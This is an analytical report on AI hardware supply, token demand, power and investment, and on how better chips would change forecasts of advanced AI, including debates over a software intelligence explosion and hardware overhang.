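Serving more requests at once raises a system's total output but sharply slows each request. In a November test, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack, produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests. Each request received 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited over nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, each received 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804.

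On the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100. Capacity also depends heavily on the links between chips. A GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which has the same kind of silicon but works in groups of eight.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales and calculated that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing power could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

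These figures are modelled, and the result would differ for short chats. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that a chatbot and an agent that operates a computer can need very different amounts of memory for the same arithmetic. Measurements also show that specifications can understate the gain. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives the GB300 1.5 times the GB200's 4-bit arithmetic speed, the same memory bandwidth, and 1.2 times the hourly cost. By these specifications, work per dollar could rise by at most 25%. The measured gain reached 131%, because the GB300's larger memory allowed a more efficient way of dividing the model among the chips.

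Better use of cheap storage can have a similar effect. WEKA and Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once on a server with eight B300 GPUs. When the server could keep old caches on solid-state drives as well as in GPU memory, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour. Without the drives, 60% of its prompt processing repeated earlier work. WEKA sells storage, so it had a reason to choose a storage-heavy test, but long coding sessions are a common use of AI.

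### Packaging, then memory

The arithmetic circuits of an AI chip are on logic dies, pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the dies hold the model. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory on a shared base with thousands of fine connections. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its main version of this packaging CoWoS.

According to Epoch AI's *Venkat Somala*, a page listing one researcher's findings, packaging limited chip production in late 2024, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited it through 2025. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used around 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

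Factories could therefore have made many more fast processors, but there was too little memory and packaging to turn them into working AI chips. AI companies can get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, who use many of the rest. But they already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so its supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers add production lines or convert lines that make ordinary memory.

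High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, and the newer GB300 has 288. Epoch AI finds that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than their computing power.

Memory was still scarce in late 2026. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) reports that AI companies' demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has caused shortages across other industries. The scarcity is especially severe for the Chinese company Huawei, because US export controls restrict its access to foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get memory from abroad.

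### Demand for tokens

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The model calculates how long a rack needs for arithmetic and for moving data, then takes the longer of the two times, because a chip can do both at once. If B people use a GB200 rack, and each sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, the arithmetic takes a total of 1.5 × B milliseconds and moving the data takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. Up to about 870 users, moving the data takes longer, so memory is the limit. Epoch AI then adjusted the model to fit 111 tests on real hardware. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

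Epoch AI based its estimate of demand on heavy users. Reportedly, some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as one of these groups, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If both trends continue from the end of 2025, as assumed in the table, demand catches up with supply after ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) years.

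| Tokens read and written per request | Supply, tokens written per second | High demand catches up | Low demand catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 0.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | already | 0.8 years |

Agents that work through long documents or large programs are likely to run short of capacity first. If capacity grew 4.6-fold, as Li later estimated, demand would still catch up, but it would take about 40% longer in each case.

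The dates are very uncertain. The estimate leaves out older chips and Google's TPUs, but it also assumes that no one uses the Blackwell chips for training. It counts tokens from small and large models equally, though a small model's tokens take far less computation. Demand would also not keep growing tenfold if prices rose.

Epoch AI expected a shortage to make the largest models more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Some of this had begun by May 2026. GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic lowered its customers' quotas at busy times and agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

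*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 21,024 listed prices and found that the price of tokens from a model of a given quality fell by about half each year. But reasoning models used so many more tokens that the price of a completed task stopped falling. A chip shortage would raise that price, affecting people with small budgets first.

Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, regards the shortage as temporary. He attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a sudden rise in demand from one use, software development, and expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centres to relieve it. Token use could also grow more slowly once most developers have adopted AI. But Epoch AI reported in November that demand for chips still exceeded supply.

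### Power and building times

At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. More efficient chips slow the growth in power use but don't stop it. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Each unit of computing power therefore took about a quarter less electricity than the year before. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.6-fold in 2026 with the same improvement in efficiency, AI data centres will need 2.6 × 0.75 = 1.95 times as much power, or nearly 60 gigawatts, by the end of the year.

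A data centre that draws one gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. At the current rate, quarterly chip sales grow almost sevenfold in that time. Companies therefore have to commit to land, buildings and electricity long before they know how many chips they can buy.

Connecting a power plant to the grid can take longer than building it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from applying for a connection to starting operation. Data centres apply through a separate process, but plants still waiting for a connection can't yet supply them with electricity.

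Some companies generate their own power to avoid the wait. When xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024, it installed gas turbines beside an old factory and had its first 100,000 GPUs running in 122 days. That speed depended on using an existing building. *China built an AI campus's first phase* (Linford, 2026) reports, from a visit by SemiAnalysis, that the energy company Envision built the first 120 megawatts of a wind-powered campus in Inner Mongolia within a year, at about a fifth of the American cost. A gigawatt site would need eight times as much power, but the example suggests that local conditions account for much of the cost of building in America.

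Politics may also slow construction in the United States. About 70% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2028 is in 13 states, ten of which held elections for governor in November 2026. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) reports that nine candidates wanted to pause new data centres. A pause in one state could push projects into another, though a new site may need its own grid connection.

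When power is scarce, a company can get more work from it by replacing old chips. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf test counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports a roughly 20-fold gain over Nvidia's previous generation. A data centre that replaced its older chips could therefore serve many more agents without a new power line, if its owner could obtain and cool the new chips.

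### How far chips can still improve

Transistors can't shrink forever, because they are made of atoms. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a model to data on nearly 2,000 GPUs and predicted that progress from smaller transistors would end between 2027 and 2035. They expected GPUs to reach between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ ordinary 32-bit operations per second, which is 1.5 to 15 times the H100's 6.7 × 10¹³.

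Chips can probably become more energy-efficient. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips. They added up the least energy a chip must lose when its transistors switch, when current meets resistance in the wires, and when current leaks through transistors that are off. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

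If efficiency improves by a third each year, as OpenAI's figures imply, a 200-fold gain would take ln 200 ÷ ln 1.33, or about 18 years, and chips would reach the limit around 2041. This estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about future transistors, and engineers may find the last part of the gain too difficult or expensive. A different technology could exceed the limit.

Neither estimate includes gains from larger memories or faster links between chips, which have recently improved inference substantially. Chips could therefore become more useful for running models even after their transistors stop shrinking.

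### Whether supply will keep growing

Money is the clearest reason to expect a slowdown. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of world economic output, and the investment already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. If the amount of computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 49% a year, spending has to rise by 68% a year, reaching nearly $5 trillion in 2029.

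The leading laboratories can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they will have over 80% within five years. They will then have little share left to gain, so their growth will have to slow unless the whole industry's speeds up.

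Investors and suppliers can also lose confidence. seldon.report's *Anthropic, Others Warn of AI Acceleration* (2026) notes that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, took a charge of $3.7 billion to cancel gas turbines that would have supplied 13 gigawatts. The cancellation is an ambiguous sign of lost confidence, because the manufacturer may sell the turbines to another data centre. Howell raises the risk that memory makers will build more capacity than they can sell, which gives them a reason to expand slowly even while prices are high.

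Much of the investment for the next few years is already under way. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and projected over $1 trillion for 2027. TSMC has committed another $100 billion to its factories in Arizona. Customers are also paying more. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, reports that by the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure.

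Capital spending grew at an annual rate of about 52% at the start of 2026, less than the 68% needed for computing power sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If spending continued to grow at 52%, with the same gains in performance per dollar, computing power sold would grow about 2.3-fold a year. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, but a gradual slowdown seems more likely than a sudden stop. Even if spending stopped growing, gains in performance per dollar would still double the computing power sold every 1.7 years, compared with every nine months now.

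## How much better hardware would bring advanced systems forward

Forecasters can predict when an advanced system could be trained by estimating how much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) it would need, then working out when a developer will have that much. They can use the same calculation to find how many months sooner this would happen with better hardware.

### Forecasts built on a compute requirement

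Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in a 2020 draft report. She asked when someone could afford to train a transformative system, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had built one, so she used biology to estimate how much computation the training would need, and called these estimates anchors.

The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which are based on how much training a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need. She estimated an even chance of a transformative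 system by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved the date to about 2040.

Cotra's forecast used growth rates that turned out to be far too low. It assumed that, after 2025, the computing power a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, the efficiency of algorithms every two to three years, and spending every two years. Together, these rates imply that effective compute would double about 13 times in a decade, growing roughly 8,000-fold. At recent rates, it grows that much in under three years.

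The amount of computation needed to train an advanced system is harder to check. Training Llama 3 70B took six times as much computation as Cotra's lowest anchor, and training GPT-6 Astra took nearly a thousand times as much. Cotra had expected a machine to need more training than a child does, but nobody can say how much more until a system succeeds.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which advanced AI arrives gradually. Different kinds of work can be automated at different levels of effective compute, and systems that can do some of the work of AI researchers help build the next ones. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, notes that the model also covers hardware research and rising investment. In Davidson's central case, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, measured by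 economic value, to being able to do all of it. Better hardware helps in such a model both by allowing larger training runs and by running the AI systems that do research.

### A worked case

Suppose an advanced system needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run so far, which is four more powers of ten. Nobody knows the true figure. Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold a year, so effective compute grows 30-fold:

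log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 6 = 0.70 + 0.78 = 1.48 powers of ten per year

4 ÷ 1.48 = 2.7 years

A one-off improvement by a factor of k then saves log₁₀ k ÷ 1.48 years. The table shows the time saved by several hardware gains. The effective training times for 100,000 GPUs are those Salpekar and colleagues calculated with the old and new recovery methods. The figure for 32,000 GPUs is the middle of the range Meta achieved.

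| Change | Time to target | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 years | – |
| Chips become ten times better, once | 2.03 years | 8 months |
| Chips become twice as good, once | 2.50 years | 2.4 months |
| Yearly gain in performance per dollar rises from 49% to 122% | 2.42 years | 3.4 months |
| Effective training time rises from 44% to 80% | 2.53 years | 2 months |
| Effective training time rises from 96% to 100% | 2.70 years | 4 days |

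A tenfold improvement in chip performance per dollar would bring the target forward by only eight months, even though it takes nearly six years to achieve at 49% a year. The effect is small because performance per dollar provides only 0.17 of the 1.48 powers of ten by which effective compute grows each year, or about 12%. Algorithms provide 0.78, and the remaining 0.53 comes mostly from buying more chips. If performance per dollar stopped improving altogether, the target would slip by only about four months.

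The fourth row squares the yearly gain (1.49² = 2.22), so chips improve twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. This faster rate saves less time than the tenfold chip because its gains build up gradually. For a target eight powers of ten away, it would save nearly seven months, while the tenfold chip would still save eight months.

These savings are upper estimates because they assume that a developer gets all the new chips immediately and that the chips are ten times better at real training. Chips with ten times the arithmetic speed but the same memory and network would save much less. If a developer could replace only half of its old chips, its capacity would rise 5.5-fold and the saving would fall to six months.

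### Changing the assumptions

The growth rates are uncertain, and the value of a better chip depends on them.

| Training compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly gain | Time to target | Saved by a tenfold better chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 36-fold | 1.8 years | 5 months |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 2.7 years | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 years | 10 months |
| 1.7-fold | 6-fold | 4.0 years | 12 months |
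| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 years | 14 months |

The faster everything else improves, the less time a hardware gain saves, because developers would soon have reached the same point without it. In the first row, algorithmic progress is twice as fast (6² = 36), which cuts the time saved by the better chip by about a third.

Uncertainty about how much computation an advanced system needs affects the date more than any of these hardware changes. An error of one power of ten in that estimate moves the date by eight months, as much as the tenfold improvement in chips. Cotra's anchors span 17 powers of ten, which would take eleven and a half years to cross even if computation grew 30-fold a year.

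The calculation also assumes that training runs can keep growing. After 2.7 years, the largest run would use about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP of physical computation, 78 times as much as today's. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect runs on H100s to be losing efficiency by that point. Improvements to networks might therefore be worth more than the table shows, because the fivefold annual growth might not continue without them. The run would also cost about 27 times as much as today's largest, even allowing for better chips.

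### Where recent progress came from

In the worked case, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of progress due to algorithms at perhaps 60% to 80%.

Measurements of algorithmic progress differ widely because they track different things. One method measures how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same pretraining loss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This method leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

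The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They placed many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never been given the same test, then estimated how quickly the computation needed to reach a given score fell. Their estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. It is probably the better guide here because the question is when systems will be able to do certain work. However, it depends on how well the tests represent that work.

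Hardware remains important because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. They have to test each idea by training models with and without it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The amount of computing power the tests need is less clear. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and found that half would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. That is good evidence that small experiments can be productive, but the other half needed more computation.

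Small experiments can also understate how much an algorithm helps at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A 2025 paper it discusses, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argues that a few such algorithms produced most of the measured gains in pretraining. If so, some of the progress that analysts credit to algorithms happened only because developers had the hardware to use them at scale.

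A better chip would bring advanced systems forward by more if extra computing power also sped up algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which the pace of algorithmic progress depends entirely on how fast the computing power for experiments grows. In that model, a tenfold better chip would bring advanced systems forward by the time computing power would otherwise take to grow tenfold. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that is about 17 months (1 ÷ log₁₀ 5 ≈ 1.43 years). The full gain would be delayed because researchers would first have to run the extra experiments.

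The tenfold chip therefore saves about eight months if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on hardware, and up to 17 months if it depends entirely on hardware. Under the same assumptions, doubling the pace of improvement in performance per dollar saves three to six and a half months. Better recovery from failures saves about two months in either case, since it mainly helps the largest runs and most experiments use far fewer chips.

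### Whether computing power would hold back automated research

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory could add labour without hiring anyone. Some forecasters expect this to start a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. Others expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to stop it, in which case hardware would be the binding constraint.

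Tom Davidson set out both sides in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

speed of progress = (½ × Kʳ + ½ × Lʳ)^(1/r)

K is the computing power for research and L is the labour, both relative to today. The number r measures how well one can replace the other. If r is 0, more labour always helps. If r is below 0, progress without extra chips has a ceiling of 2^(−1/r), however much labour is added. Economists often express r as an elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − r), which is below 1 whenever there is a ceiling.

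| r | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. With that value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as it is now. Since ideas also get harder to find, an intelligence explosion would soon end.

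Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide. In studies like these, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while automated research might increase labour a thousandfold or more. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. And a laboratory can do things that a factory can't, such as running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early.

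Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those. Davidson answers that laboratories have been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a strong argument against the idea that labour can't replace large experiments at all. It is weaker against the idea that labour can only partly replace them, because the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same years and may have made up for some of the loss.

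Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of four laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the laboratories shifted strongly towards chips, as they should have if the two can replace each other. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, high enough that there would be no ceiling.

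Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis on the assumption that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and got an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no figures for how much computing power the companies used for research. They assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, this assumption means that the number of large experiments a laboratory can run never changes, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The elasticity still matters a great deal. If it is below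 1, an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed team of human researchers, and they find that implausible.

### What happened at Anthropic

Some direct evidence was available by late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

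The size of the effect is uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the tests, and was 1.4-fold with other companies' models included. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI has helped researchers. If training compute grows at its old rate but effective compute grows twice as fast, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast (2.9 times with the growth rates in the worked case). If labour and computing power matter equally for research, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or roughly four- to ninefold allowing for uncertainty. Ideas have also become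 harder to find, so she puts the current increase in labour at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them 12 times as productive.

A tenfold gain in labour and a 2.5- to 3-fold gain in speed fit every row of the table from −0.4 to 0. These gains count against the lowest row and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, but they can't show whether Epoch AI or Davidson is right, because those two positions give nearly the same result until labour has grown a hundredfold or more.

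Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the speed-up in software, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share falls below half. On this view, much of the acceleration came from hardware used for experiments rather than for larger training runs.

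A doubling of speed also doesn't mean that acceleration has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself, without more people or chips, if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a scale that combines many tests) raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold gain. The estimate is rough, and they think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Until then, progress depends on growth in the other inputs, including hardware.

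### Faster researchers or more of them

Better inference hardware can let a laboratory run more AI researchers at once or make each one think faster. Faster thinking is more useful, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. They duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Cotra compares the help Anthropic's staff now get to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved the same.

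Economists describe the loss from researchers duplicating each other's work with an exponent, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the stepping-on-toes parameter. If the parameter is 0.5, ten times as many researchers do √10, or about 3.2, times as much useful work. Researchers who think ten times as fast do ten times as much, as long as nothing else slows them down.

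On existing chips, however, extra speed greatly reduces capacity. In the November test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, cutting the number of simultaneous requests from 1,536 to five made each one five times faster. At the higher speed, the laboratory could run only 1/307 as many researchers. It would benefit only if 307 times as many researchers would do less than five times as much work, which requires an exponent below about 0.28. For most research, the larger, slower group would do more. Hardware that makes each model faster without such a loss of capacity is therefore more valuable than either figure alone suggests.

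Experiments also limit the benefit of fast thinking. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for models to train, even instant thought would only double its pace. *My picture of the present in AI* describes a similar effect at an earlier stage, when AI made engineering at leading laboratories about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall progress by only 15% to 20%. The overall gain was smaller because engineering was only part of the researchers' work, their work was only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms were only one source of progress.

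### If growth in computing power slows

The worked example assumed that hardware would improve more than expected. Forecasters have paid more attention to the opposite possibility, that developers will soon struggle to keep adding computing power at the same rate.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger investments take longer to pay off. A company can rent $30 million of GPUs almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. An investment of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Investors who want to see returns before they spend more therefore have to wait longer each time.

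Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing equipment, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but with the delays Epoch AI expected 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold step would postpone the date by less than two years, so most of the postponement comes from delays accumulating over successive rounds of investment. The forecast is therefore sensitive to how long investors wait, and Epoch AI allows that the delay per step might be as short as four months.

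Investors have not waited so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed spending on computing power as growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the forecast. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The argument concerns still larger sums, so these figures don't refute it, but the slowdown had not yet reached the leading laboratories.

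Whitfill and colleagues calculated how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's abilities. They measured those abilities by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months. Computing power also grew at a steady rate, and in their model the two growth rates are proportional. If computing power takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon.

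If growth slows from about 2028, as it does under OpenAI's own spending plans, agents that can do a month of work with 50% reliability are projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The model's weakest assumption is that labour is irrelevant, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The evidence for a steady link between computing power and time horizon comes from only two families of models, and their gains levelled off somewhat at the high end. The acceleration at Anthropic is a problem for the model if AI labour caused it, but not if Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments caused much of it.

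The same disagreement greatly affects the worked case. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold a year to 2.24-fold (the square root of five) while algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the target would be reached ten months later. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the wait would double from 2.7 years to 5.4.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang, an idea Nick Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014), exists when the world has far more computing power than a capable system would need and lacks only the right algorithm. Once someone finds the algorithm, developers can run it on a large scale almost immediately. During an overhang, better hardware does little to bring the first advanced system closer, but it makes the eventual change more abrupt.

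Training a model creates some overhang, because a cluster large enough to train it can also run a great many copies of it. The memory calculation for Kimi K2.6, for example, implies that 100,000 GB300 chips could hold about six million coding agents.

Better algorithms add to the overhang by making old hardware sufficient for new purposes. At the utilisation Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, enough to train most of the Claude models of 2026. The largest known data centre could do more than 40 such runs at once. backslashN worries about the effect on international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Such agreements assume that smaller, unmonitored clusters can't produce dangerous systems, which may stop being true.

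An overhang could also make a pause in training less effective. Suppose governments stopped large training runs for two years while the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. When the pause ended, developers would have nearly seven times as much capacity and could make up about seven months of lost progress with their first large run. If research on algorithms had also continued at its old pace, the pause would have delayed the target by less than five months.

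That calculation probably overstates the rebound. Chip makers expand because AI companies buy their products, and a long ban on large training runs would reduce that demand. But companies would still need chips to run existing models, so chip makers' growth would probably not stop.

### When institutions set the pace

All these forecasts concern when a system will exist, but its effects may come much later. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the slower pace of change in people and organisations will determine how fast society is transformed. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues also point to resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

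If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a chip that brings an advanced system forward by eight months would bring most of the system's benefits forward by less. A new drug that is ready for testing eight months earlier still has to go through the same trials, and a hospital may take years to change how it works. Cheaper hardware can help with adoption where price is the obstacle, but not where the obstacle is regulation or the need to retrain workers. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these delays as fixed, and want to study which of them institutions could safely shorten.

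The argument is less convincing for AI research itself, where a laboratory can adopt a new tool the day it is ready. For this case, Kapoor and colleagues argue instead that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so both findings could be correct. Agents may be making human researchers much faster but still be unable to replace them. In that case, the supplies of good researchers and chips would both limit progress.
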